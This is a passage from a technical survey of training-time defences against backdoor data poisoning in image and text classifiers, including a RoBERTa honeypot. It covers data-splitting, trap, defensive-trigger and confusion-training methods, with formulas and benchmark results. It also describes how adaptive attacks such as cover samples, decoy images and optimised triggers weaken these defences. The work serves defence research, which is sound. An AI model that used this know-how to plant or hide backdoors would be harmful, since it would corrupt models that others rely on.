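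With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DBD held BadNets, Blend and WaNet to success rates between 0.39% and 1.73%. With 2.5% poisoned, it held the label-consistent attack to 0.34% or less. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues learned the features with labels and kept everything else the same, all four attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. Stopping after the second stage gave success rates of 5% to 7% but a clean accuracy of only about 82%, so the semi-supervised stage recovers roughly ten points of clean accuracy.

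DBD was also tested against an attacker who knows the method and designs a trigger, covering the whole image, to make poisoned images cluster together even when the network trains without labels. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time against an undefended network and 1.02% of the time against DBD.

Other researchers got much worse results with DBD. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, tested it with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and seven attacks succeeded 96.40% of the time on average. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, blame the second stage, in which the last layers train on all the poisoned labels and may still learn the backdoor.

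Measurements by Zhao and Wressnegger fit that explanation. A random half of the data would contain about 50% of the poison. Under a Blend attack on CIFAR-10, DBD's suspect half contained 42%. Under BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, it contained less than 1%. Almost all the poison was therefore in the supposedly clean half, which keeps its labels, and made up 19.9% of that half, twice its share of the full training set. Once the last layers have learned the trigger, poisoned images have low losses, so a rule that treats low-loss examples as clean selects them.

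### Scoring images by their response to rotation

Chen, Wu and Wang replaced the loss with a different score. In a backdoored network, the trigger dominates a poisoned image's features. Rotating or skewing the image disturbs the trigger, and the features move back towards those of the real object. The features of clean images change less. Their score is the size of the change,

$$\Delta(x) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(\tau(x))\|^2,$$

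where $\tau$ is the transformation and the features $\phi$ come from a network that has trained on the poisoned data for a few epochs.

The D-ST method splits the images cautiously into three groups, treating the 20% with the smallest change as clean, the 5% with the largest change as poisoned, and the other 75% as uncertain. The network learns its features from all the images but uses labels only for the clean 20%. The last layer then trains on the clean 20%, with weak gradient ascent on the suspected 5%.

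Two baselines show why D-ST uses only some of the labels to learn features. Learning features with no labels, then training the last layer as usual, gave an average clean accuracy of 84.65% and an attack success rate of 45.75%. Learning features with all the labels raised these to 93.43% and 93.73%. D-ST used a fifth of the labels and reached 91.66% and 1.21%, so it recovered most of the accuracy while keeping the attack success rate low.

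The score only works if rotation and similar changes to the image break the trigger. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested three triggers at a poisoning rate of 5% in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. D-ST caught all the images with a small pattern in the corner, but only about 30% of those with a blended picture or a faint high-frequency pattern, both of which survive such changes.

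### Revising the split during training

DBD and D-ST both depend heavily on an early judgment about each image. ASD, by Gao and colleagues, starts with ten trusted images per class and treats the rest as unlabelled. As semi-supervised training proceeds, it adds the images with the lowest losses to the clean pool, along with their labels. It picks them class by class at first, so that no class dominates a small pool, and later from the whole set, because a quota for each class would admit poisoned images from the target class.

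By then, most clean images have losses near zero, but some hard ones still have losses as high as the poisoned images. To separate them, the trainer copies the network, trains the copy for one epoch on all the data with the given labels, and compares each image's loss before and after. Suppose a blurry frog labelled "frog" and a triggered frog labelled "airplane" both start with a loss of 3. After the epoch, the first might have a loss of 2.7 and the second 0.5, because the trigger is much easier to learn. The trainer adds the images whose loss fell least to the clean pool and discards the copy.

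Six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 1.1% of the time on average against ASD. Networks trained with ASD had a clean accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 94.2% for undefended networks. Training took about 10,000 seconds, compared with 46,000 for DBD and 3,200 for ABL. Gao and colleagues also added their one-epoch test to DBD, which shortened its last stage from 190 epochs to 25, and attacks then succeeded about 4% of the time.

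PIPD, the method of Chen, Wu and Zhou, repeats the sorting itself. It begins with two small samples from ABL's first stage: the 1% of images with the lowest losses, presumed poisoned, and the 20% with the highest, presumed clean. It then looks for channels inside the network (groups of neurons that respond to the same visual pattern) that react unusually strongly to the presumed poison. The score for channel $i$ is

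$$d_i = \max_{x \in P} f_i(x) - (\mu_i + 3\sigma_i),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the channel's response to an image, $P$ is the presumed poison, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response over the presumed clean images. The trainer adds up each image's responses in the highest-scoring channels and divides the totals into a low and a high group. The low group joins the clean sample, which gives better estimates of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, and the process repeats for up to eight rounds.

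Repeating the sorting greatly reduced attack success in a test with 20% of the data poisoned. The BadNets attack succeeded 99.81% of the time after one round and 0.54% after two. The Blend attack succeeded 98.73% of the time after one round, 50.46% after two, and 0.72% after three. Clean accuracy rose by about one point.

At 5% poisoning, PIPD caught 99.95% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean images. ABL's isolation step caught 90.64% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1.07% of the clean images. DBD and ASD wrongly flagged almost half of the clean images because they set aside half of the data.

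### Using evidence from outside the poisoned data

Apart from ASD's few trusted images, the methods so far rely on scores from networks that learned from the poison. CLIP, the model pretrained on images and captions, can estimate how well a label fits an image without any training on the dataset. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ranks each image twice, once by the loss of its label under CLIP and once by its loss under the suspect network after five epochs.

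An image counts as suspect if it is in the top 10% of the first ranking or the bottom 10% of the second. A triggered frog labelled as an airplane has a high loss under CLIP. A clean-label poisoned airplane does not, but the trigger gives it an unusually low loss under the suspect network. The clean part consists of images outside both the top 20% of the first ranking and the bottom 20% of the second. The trainer then repairs the backdoored network by training it on the clean part, applying gradient ascent to the suspect part, and teaching it to imitate CLIP's predictions on the suspect images.

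Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 0.2%. Clean accuracy was 93.2%, higher than the 91.7% without the defense. Much of this protection comes from CLIP's predictions. Without them, the same split and unlearning left an average attack success rate of 53.5%, and 93.8% for clean-label attacks.

CLIP may be inaccurate on the trainer's task, which could weaken the defense. On SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, and one of three attacks still succeeded 100% of the time. This was the only such failure across 17 datasets. Xu and colleagues also tested backdoored copies of CLIP, and the defended network did not acquire the backdoor, though they tried this only with a simple patch.

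Prototype-guided learning uses trusted images more directly than ASD does. Guo and colleagues average the features of the ten trusted images in each class into a prototype. During training, they assign every image to the prototype it resembles most, while keeping the classes roughly equal in size, and train only on images whose assigned class matches the label. Each image also has a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on how close its features are to those of trusted images with the same label. If the weight is negative, the network unlearns the image's label until it no longer predicts it.

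The defense combines two checks because some attacks break the assumption that networks learn poisoned images quickly. An attacker can add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These train the network to ignore the trigger while the poisoned images train it to respond to the trigger, so the backdoor develops slowly. A low poisoning rate also slows it. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method caught on CIFAR-10.

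| Method | Corner pattern, 5% poisoned | Corner pattern, 0.3% poisoned | Blended picture with cover samples, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% | 2% | 0% |
| PIPD | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| ASD | 100% | 12% | 39% |
| Prototype-guided learning | 99% | 100% | 96% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the training set contains only 150 poisoned images, yet the corner pattern succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended network. PIPD failed because it relies on ABL's first stage to find some of the poison. Chen, Wu and Zhou had shown that PIPD tolerates a starting sample in which 80% of the presumed poison is really clean, but if ABL's first stage finds no poison at all, PIPD has nothing to compare the clean images with.

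Prototype-guided learning kept attack success rates below 2% and clean accuracy above 91% against the attacks in the table and a high-frequency clean-label attack. Guo and colleagues then built an adaptive attack that succeeded 66% of the time. Its trigger also worked 64% of the time on a model trained on only clean data, so it behaves like an adversarial example, which sorting the training data cannot stop.

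### HARVEY: learning the backdoor on purpose

Most of these methods look for images that are certainly clean. Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY instead looks for poisoned images, using a throwaway reference network that has learned the backdoor and little else. If this network confidently predicts an image's label, the image is probably poisoned.

The score is reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\sum_k q(k|x) \log p(k|x)$, where $p$ holds the network's probabilities and $q$ holds the label's, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two:

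$$L_{RCE} = -\sum_k p(k|x) \log q(k|x).$$

The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so a tiny number $\epsilon$ replaces the zeros in $q$. Writing $C = -\log \epsilon$ and $y$ for the labelled class,

$$L_{RCE} = -p(y|x) \log 1 + C \sum_{k \neq y} p(k|x) = C\,\big(1 - p(y|x)\big),$$

because $\log 1 = 0$ and the probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - p(y|x)$. The loss runs from 0 to $C$, and HARVEY splits the data at the midpoint. Setting $C(1 - p(y|x)) = C/2$ gives $p(y|x) = 0.5$, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. An image is suspect if the reference network gives its label a probability above one half.

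Ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p(y|x)$, depends on the same probability and ranks the images in the same order. A cut at $\log 2$, about 0.69, would produce exactly the same split, so the advantage of the reversed version is its fixed scale with a natural midpoint. Zhao and Wressnegger report that switching to cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy under WaNet from 93.56% to 84.07%, but they set the cross-entropy threshold at 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.007. At that threshold, many more clean images count as suspect. DBD differs because it uses a weighted sum of the two losses to train its last layers as well as to rank the images.

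HARVEY has four stages:

1. The trainer trains a network on all the data for 20 epochs. The half of the images with the lowest loss becomes the first suspect set.
2. A new reference network trains for 20 rounds. In each round it learns from suspect images for ten epochs, using the ABL loss with a very low threshold, and then unlearns the images that currently look clean for one epoch. The trainer splits all the data again at $p = 0.5$ and passes the most suspicious half of the suspect set to the next round. A few images from every class go along with them, so that no class disappears.
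3. The trainer sorts the final suspect set once more, with the reference network from the first round, and returns the images with a high loss to the clean part.
4. A fresh network trains on the clean part in the ordinary way.

The third stage deals with the target class. By the last round, the reference network relies so heavily on the backdoor that most clean images of the target class remain in the suspect set, and training without them gives poor clean accuracy. This stage therefore uses the network from the first round, which can still distinguish a real airplane from a frog with the trigger added. Using the network from round nine instead lowered clean accuracy.

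Without the unlearning in the second stage, clean accuracy dropped to between 81% and 88%, and WaNet's success rate rose from 1.22% to 8.14%. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) strengthens a backdoored model in a similar way, after first splitting the training set by how well examples resist perturbation.

### Five defences against six attacks

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with ABL, DBD, D-ST and CBD, which trains a clean network to be as independent as possible of a backdoored one. The attacks were BadNets, Trojan, Blend, the label-consistent attack, the input-aware attack and WaNet. Each poisoned 10% of the training set, except the label-consistent attack, which poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. The paper reports the hours for CIFAR-10 as a whole.

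| Defence | Average attack success | Worst case | Average clean accuracy | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 100% | 93.73% | 0.52 |
| HARVEY | 0.85% | 1.43% | 93.56% | 0.95 |
| ABL | 11.23% | 55.81% | 88.49% | 0.56 |
| CBD | 16.41% | 69.10% | 90.09% | 0.60 |
| D-ST | 25.46% | 99.72% | 91.62% | 1.76 |
| DBD | 73.04% | 100% | 91.46% | 19.25 |

(The printed averages differ a little from the means of the six attacks listed in the paper, which are 0.76% for HARVEY and 68.84% for DBD, but the order of the defences is the same.)

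The other four defences each had at least one serious failure. ABL and D-ST did worst against WaNet, and CBD did worst against the input-aware attack. HARVEY takes almost twice as long as ordinary training, whereas DBD takes 37 times as long, mostly because it trains for 1,000 epochs without labels.

HARVEY's average recall was 99.71% and its average precision 65.96%. At those rates, with 5,000 poisoned images in the training set, it would miss about 15 of them and discard about 2,600 clean ones, or 6% of the clean data. Discarding those clean images evidently did little harm, since clean accuracy fell by only 0.17 points. DBD's recall was 60.23% and its precision 12.05%. D-ST caught only 23.62% of the poisoned images in the WaNet test, which explains why that attack succeeded almost every time.

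HARVEY kept its advantage on harder tasks and with smaller networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the most effective attack succeeded 0.48% of the time against HARVEY, while every attack succeeded 100% of the time against DBD. With a much smaller network on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded an average of 1.19% of the time against HARVEY and 82.87% against D-ST, probably because a small network learns the objects poorly but can still learn a trigger. On clean CIFAR-10 data, HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points with ResNet-18 and 0.9 with the smaller network.

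The HARVEY paper made this comparison itself. It gave ABL the best of six thresholds for each attack, which favours ABL, and ran DBD with its default settings. The averages for such methods vary widely between research groups. The next table shows average attack success on CIFAR-10 in four papers, with a dash where a paper did not test the method.

| Defence | Gao and colleagues | Chen, Wu and Zhou | Xu and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger |
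|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 2.1% | 2.70% | 43.7% | 11.23% |
| DBD | 17.0% | 3.51% | 42.7% | 73.04% |
| ASD | 1.1% | 1.66% | 45.7% | – |
| PIPD | – | 0.43% | 20.3% | – |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of attacks. Xu and colleagues included two in which the attacker changes only the labels. PIPD did badly on both, and without them its average would be about 8%. But the groups also report different results for the same attack against the same method. Blend succeeded against DBD 0.7% of the time in tests by Gao and colleagues, 100% in those by Xu and colleagues, and 99.91% in those by Zhao and Wressnegger. The low DBD average from Chen, Wu and Zhou is weak support for the method, because their figures for BadNets, Blend and WaNet match those in the original DBD paper to the last decimal and may repeat them. No other group in the table tested HARVEY, so its 0.85% is unconfirmed, as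 PIPD's 0.43% was before other groups tested PIPD.

An attacker who knows how HARVEY works might try to mislead the reference network. Zhao and Wressnegger test this in the appendix by replacing part of the clean data with many copies of a single airplane image, which a network learns as easily as it learns a trigger. They tried both airplane and automobile as the target class. The highest attack success rate was 2.57%, for WaNet, and clean accuracy fell to between 88.12% and 92.34%, partly because the copies had replaced other clean images.

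This attack adds a decoy but leaves the poison as easy to learn as before. Cover samples would be a harder test because they slow the learning that HARVEY depends on. The closest attack in its evaluation is WaNet, which HARVEY held to 1.22%. However, WaNet's correctly labelled images include some with a disturbed version of the warp, whereas true cover samples carry the trigger itself.

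## Confining the backdoor to a removable part, or overriding it with a defensive trigger

HARVEY trains a throwaway network to absorb the backdoor, then uses it to decide which images to keep. Other defences train the main network on all the data, steer the backdoor into a small part of that network, and remove that part before deployment. Still others leave the attacker's backdoor in place and add a second trigger, controlled by the defender, that overrides it.

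### Why a small branch learns the trigger

Jiang and colleagues gave their network a second head on the assumption that a few layers are enough to learn a trigger. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested this assumption by adding a shortcut to a 16-layer network, a second path of only two convolution blocks from the image to the final classifier. They averaged the predictions of the two paths and trained both on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. In the first few epochs, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main path.

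They also compared the sizes of the gradients reaching the two paths. Before training, the ratio was about 1 for all images. Within six epochs it rose above 20 for images poisoned with BadNets and above 1,000 for SIG, but it stayed near 1 for clean images. Once the shortcut predicts the attacker's class, the combined prediction fits the label, so the main path has little left to learn from the poisoned image.

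This head start doesn't last. When Zhu and colleagues trained the two-path network to the end with only the classification loss and then removed the shortcut, five attacks still succeeded 90.79% of the time on average. The trainer therefore has to keep the two paths separate throughout training.

### Trapping and Removing

Their method, Trapping and Removing, combines the predictions of the main path, $P_o$, and the shortcut, $P_h$, with weights that differ for each image:

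$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o) + E(P_h)}, \qquad w_h = 1 - w_o.$$

Here $E$ is the entropy of a prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the prediction becomes less certain. The less certain path gets more weight. If the main path's entropy is 0.9 and the shortcut's is 0.1, the main path gets 90% of the weight.

For the first epoch, the trainer uses only $L_c$, the cross-entropy loss of the combined prediction. After that, the loss has five terms:

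$$L = L_c + L_{dpf} + \alpha L_{dpp} + L_g + L_h.$$

Write $f_o$ and $f_h$ for the features from the two paths, and $c_o^y$ and $c_h^y$ for the average features that each path gave to images labelled $y$ in the previous epoch. The four added terms, each averaged over the training images, are:

- $L_{dpf} = \cos(f_o, f_h)$, which pushes the two paths' features apart.
- $L_{dpp} = -\|P_o - P_h\|_2$, which pushes their predictions apart.
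- $L_g = \cos(f_o, c_h^y) + \cos(f_h, c_o^y)$, which pushes each path away from what the other learned earlier.
- $L_h = -\cos(f_h, c_h^y)$, which keeps the shortcut close to what it has already learned.

For an image poisoned with BadNets and labelled as an airplane, the shortcut confidently predicts "airplane" after the first epoch. Because this prediction has low entropy, the main path gets most of the weight, and for a while the classification loss pushes it towards the backdoor. But $L_{dpp}$ penalises the main path when its prediction matches the shortcut's, and $L_h$ holds the shortcut in place. The main path becomes uncertain and then predicts a different class.

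In one example from the paper, the shortcut ended up giving "airplane" a probability above 0.9999, and the main path gave "ship" a probability of almost exactly 1. Because the main path was now more certain, nearly all the weight went to the shortcut. The combined prediction therefore matched the label, and the classification loss no longer pushed the main path towards "airplane". With the shortcut removed, the network classifies this image as a ship, which is also wrong. The main path often predicts an arbitrary class other than the attacker's.

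Clean photographs of airplanes are the hardest clean examples for this method. The shortcut soon predicts "airplane" for every image, which is correct for these, so $L_{dpp}$ pushes the main path away from the right answer. The entropy weights partly counteract this because the main path stays less certain than the shortcut, keeps most of the weight, and continues to learn from the label. The defended network classified 84.40% of clean airplanes correctly, compared with 90.80% for a network trained on clean data. No other class changed by more than 2.8 percentage points.

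Zhu and colleagues tested the defence against ten attacks while training ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate fell from 94.54% to 0.44%, and clean accuracy from 94.50% to 93.44%. WaNet had the highest remaining success rate, at 1.86%. On entirely clean data, the 16-layer network reached 90.37% accuracy with the defence and 91.19% with ordinary training. The defence needs no trusted images and lengthened training by about a quarter.

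Fine-tuning is easier to defend because a pretrained network already has good features for real objects, and the poisoned images stand apart from the start. The defence was tested on three vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) fine-tuned on ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned. It cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 97% to 98% down to between 0.08% and 0.76%, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

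### Earlier ways to trap a backdoor

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, used the last few layers of the network as the trap. They split a network into a large stem and a small classification head, and added a temporary third part that tries to redraw the input image from the stem's features:

$$\min \; L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{rec}}.$$

The first term is the classification loss and the second measures how far the redrawn image is from the original. To redraw a triggered automobile, the stem has to keep information about the automobile, so it can't simply give the image the features of an airplane. The head has no such constraint and learns the backdoor. The trainer then discards the head and trains a new one on a small trusted set, with the stem frozen.

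On CIFAR-10, with a trusted set of 2,500 images, this reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.95% to 4.75%, and clean accuracy from 88.54% to 82.93%. Without the redrawing task, one attack with an almost invisible trigger still succeeded 99.99% of the time after the head was replaced. Using only the final layer as the head left the four attacks tested with success rates above 96%, because the backdoor was also in the stem. A five-layer head stopped most of them, but clean accuracy fell to about 75% because 2,500 images are too few to train that many layers well.

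*Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a trap for backdoors in text classifiers. Developers usually make these classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labelled text. The model's lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, and its higher layers represent meaning. Tang and colleagues froze one such model, RoBERTa, and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. The classifiers trained on the lower layers had a very low loss on poisoned sentences but a high loss on clean ones.

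They therefore attach a small "honeypot" classifier to the first layer and train it with the generalised cross-entropy loss,

$$L_{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y(x)^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla L_{GCE} = p_y(x)^q \, \nabla L_{CE}.$$

In the second formula, each example's usual gradient is multiplied by $p_y(x)^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an example whose label has a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one at 0.01 keeps only 10%. The honeypot therefore learns mainly from examples whose labels it already predicts with high probability, and these are mostly poisoned.

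After a warm-up epoch, the main classifier trains alongside the honeypot. For each example, the training program divides the honeypot's loss by the main classifier's recent average loss. If the ratio is below 0.1, the program excludes the example from the main classifier's training. This keeps the main classifier's loss high and the ratio low, so the example tends to stay excluded. The trainer removes the honeypot at the end.

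On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, all four attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. With the honeypot, the attack that inserts a nonsense word succeeded 6.56% of the time, and the one that inserts a sentence succeeded 7.71% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by about one point, to 93.15% on average. With only two classes, a classifier of that accuracy without a backdoor would also misclassify roughly 7% of the other class's sentences as the target class, so little of the backdoor may remain in these two cases.

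The honeypot was less effective when the trigger was a biblical writing style (20.87% attack success) or a particular sentence structure (22.90%). These triggers involve the whole sentence, so a classifier given only low-level features has less information about them. With the best of five other defences, those two attacks succeeded about 60% of the time.

CBD, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, uses two complete networks. The first trains on the poisoned data for only about five epochs, long enough to learn the backdoor but not the harder clean images. The trainer then freezes it and trains a second network, in which each image has the weight

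$$w(x) = \frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x) + L_C(x)},$$

where $L_B$ and $L_C$ are the image's losses under the first and second networks. A poisoned image with losses of 0.01 and 2.3 gets a weight of about 0.004. A clean image with a loss of 1.5 under both gets 0.5.

CBD also makes the second network's features statistically independent of the first's. It trains a third network to detect whether a pair of feature lists, one from each of the first two networks, came from the same image or from two different images. It trains the second network to make these two cases indistinguishable. CBD keeps only the second network.

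Zhang and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of about 1% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Later tests found higher success rates, averaging 16.41% in Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison of five defences and 34.73% across Zhu and colleagues' ten attacks with ResNet-18, where clean accuracy was 84.67%. A possible reason for the lost accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged, is that the first network learns some real features and the second then has to avoid them. *Learning from Distinction* (2024) also bases its training-time defence on a second model, which has low capacity.

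### A second trigger that overrides the first

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, plant a backdoor as a defence. They first flag 5% of the training images as suspicious, using ABL's isolation step. A separate classifier, trained on a trusted set equal to 5% of the data, then predicts what each flagged image shows. If the prediction differs from the label, they stamp a black 2 × 2-pixel square in the image's top-left corner and replace the label with the prediction. The rest of training is unchanged.

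Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to images of frogs and labels them as airplanes. In the modified data, the trigger alone predicts "airplane", but the trigger together with the defender's stamp predicts whatever the image seems to show. After deployment, the defender stamps every incoming image. The stamp cancels the trigger on a triggered frog and should change nothing on an ordinary one, which the network would already classify by its appearance.

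In *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024), the defender adds a secret trigger to trusted images and changes their labels by a reversible rule, such as moving each class to the next one in the list, so that "frog" becomes "horse" in CIFAR-10. At test time, the defender adds the same trigger to each input and reverses the rule on the network's output. This method doesn't require finding any poisoned images. The table shows what the two methods should produce for a frog.

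| Image | Liu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No added pattern | Frog | Frog |
| Attacker's trigger only | Airplane | Airplane |
| Defender's trigger only | Frog | Horse, converted to frog |
| Both triggers | Frog | Horse, converted to frog |

In the method of Wei and colleagues, the attack success rate can make the defence look better than it is. If the attacker's trigger overrides the defensive one, the network predicts the attacker's target, "airplane", which the rule converts to "truck", the class before it in the circular list. The image is still misclassified, but it doesn't count as a successful attack. An attacker who knew the rule could aim for "automobile" instead, which converts to "airplane". Accuracy on triggered images would reveal these misclassifications.

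The stamp of Liu and colleagues reduced the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.45% to 0.52%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.02% to 92.44%. But because many of the guessed labels were wrong, the network correctly classified only 72.95% of triggered images, compared with 86.86% with ABL in the same tests. To address this, the defender can compare the predictions with and without the stamp and reject any image for which they differ. This approach either rejected or correctly classified 99.39% of triggered images, but it also rejected 3.39% of clean images.

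Training the stamp also requires enough poisoned examples. In a test of the input-aware attack with 10% of the data poisoned, flagging 1% of the images left an attack success rate of 53.71%, while flagging 5% left 0.46%. Flagging too many images is less harmful. With 1% poisoned and 10% flagged, the attack succeeded 0.87% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by four points.

Zhu and colleagues tested the defensive trigger of Wei and colleagues using a clean set equal to 10% of the training data. With ResNet-18, the average attack success rate was 1.50%, but clean accuracy was only 81.70%, almost 13 points below the undefended networks. With PreActResNet-18, a variant of the same network, the average attack success rate was 1.60% and clean accuracy was 91.16%.

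Both defences leave the attacker's backdoor in the network. The attack works again if anyone runs the network without the defensive trigger. Keeping that trigger secret also matters, because an attacker who knew it beforehand could add training images with both triggers, labelled as airplanes.

### Confusion training

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, poison the data a second time to reveal the first poisoning. They assign random labels to a small trusted set, with as few as 500 images for CIFAR-10. They then train a temporary network on heavily weighted batches of these images and lightly weighted batches from the suspect dataset.

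The random labels destroy the link between what an image shows and its class. A frog in the trusted set may be labelled "truck" in one batch and "cat" in another, so the network can't learn to recognise frogs. None of the trusted images contains the attacker's trigger, so the link between the trigger and "airplane" survives. After this training, the network still predicts the labels of most poisoned images but few clean ones. The trainer removes the images whose labels the network still predicts and trains a new network on the rest.

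A network guessing at random among ten classes would match about a tenth of the clean labels, so a match suggests poisoning but doesn't prove it. The method's advantage over ABL and HARVEY is that it makes clean images hard to learn, whereas they depend on the trigger already being much easier to learn. Qi and colleagues tested it against 14 attacks on three image datasets and one malware dataset, and found that it detected poison better than 11 other defences.

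### When the trigger is not the easiest thing to learn

All the traps depend on a difference between the trigger and the real features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without some assumption about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. For example, a snowy background that appears in most photographs of one animal predicts that animal's label much as a trigger would. The paper's own detector relies on the explicit assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Traps rely on a similar assumption, that the backdoor is the easiest feature to learn.

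Zhu and colleagues found how narrow the margin can be when they changed the size of their shortcut. Its standard form has two blocks, each with an attention step that amplifies the most informative regions of the image. These are the attack success rates for the 16-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Shortcut | BadNets | Label-consistent | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.00% | 1.01% | 86.34% | 81.71% |
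| Two blocks, no attention | 0.00% | 2.73% | 88.08% | 81.41% |
| Two blocks (standard) | 0.00% | 0.74% | 1.06% | 1.33% |
| Three blocks | 0.00% | 1.07% | 65.16% | 80.41% |

The input-aware attack and WaNet have complex triggers, and their training data includes correctly labeled images with a disturbed or mismatched trigger. A small shortcut can't learn these triggers reliably. A large shortcut can learn them, but it becomes so confident that the main path keeps most of the weight and learns the backdoor as well. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 90% for both attacks in every row, so it doesn't show whether the main path has learned the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the shortcut for new attacks, but a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate needed to guide the adjustment.

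The same paper tests three attacks designed to defeat the trap, and the defence kept the attack success rate at 1.90% or less for all of them. In one, the attacker optimised the trigger to be hard for the shortcut to learn. During that optimisation, the attack success rate was 55.59% for the shortcut and 99.84% for the main path. But when the defender trained a new network from random weights, the shortcut still learned the poisoned images first. Because the trigger didn't stay hard to learn, this experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against a trigger that did.

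Tang and colleagues used a more direct way to make the trigger harder to learn, keeping the correct labels on half of the sentences that contained it, as an attacker using cover samples would. The attack then succeeded 18.31% of the time against the honeypot, and 24.90% of the time when they also poisoned fewer sentences and used only part of the trigger during training. The comparable attack without these changes succeeded 7.71% of the time.

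The opposite problem arises when useful features are as easy to learn as the trigger. The trap learns them too, and they are lost when it is removed. In Trapping and Removing, giving the two paths equal weights stopped BadNets completely, but clean accuracy was only 82.22% because some of the easy images were learned by the shortcut instead of the main path. Fixing the main path's weight at 0.9 raised accuracy to 88.71%, but the attack then succeeded 92.28% of the time. The entropy weights avoid most of this conflict, but clean accuracy under BadNets and Blend was still somewhat lower when only 1% of the data was poisoned, since a weaker backdoor is harder to distinguish from easy clean features.

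The text honeypot's main classifier ignores examples that fall below a threshold. A low threshold lets poison through, while a high one reduces clean accuracy. On SST-2, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 let through enough poison for the attack to succeed 34.57% of the time. Raising it to 0.4 made the classifier ignore many useful sentences, and clean accuracy fell from 93.71% to 83.54%.

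## Limiting how much individual examples can change the model

Traps, filters and unlearning mostly rely on a trigger that many training images share. Triggerless targeted poisoning, which makes the model assign one chosen test image to the target class, uses only a few slightly altered images with correct labels. The defences in this section try to reduce the effect of such images on the weights.

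### How a few gradients move one image

Let $x^*$ be the chosen test image, $t$ the target class, and $g^* = \nabla_\theta L(x^*, t)$ the gradient that $x^*$ would produce if it were in the training set with the label $t$. A small training step on a batch $B$ with gradients $g_i$ changes the loss $L(x^*, t)$ by about

$$-\frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot g^* = -\frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \|g_i\| \, \|g^*\| \cos(g_i, g^*).$$

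An example therefore pulls $x^*$ towards the target class if its gradient points roughly the same way as $g^*$, and a longer gradient pulls harder. Clean images from the true class of $x^*$ tend to pull it back, so the poisons have to outweigh them throughout training. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) state this as the condition that the average gradient of the poisons must stay close to $g^*$ at all the weights the network passes through.

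This is easy to arrange when only the last layer trains. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that layer's weights $W$ is

$$\nabla_W L(x, y) = \big(p(x) - e_y\big)\,\phi(x)^\top,$$

where $p(x)$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. A poison with the label $t$ and the same features as $x^*$ has the same gradient as $x^*$ would. The features never change, so the match lasts, which explains why one feature-collision image was enough in the dog-and-fish trials. When every layer trains, the match has to hold across millions of weights, and the attacker can only change each pixel a little.

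Yang and colleagues searched sets of 500 poisons for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. For gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, that subset was 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images. For Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds $x^*$ with poisons in feature space, it was about 90% when only the last layer was trained.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

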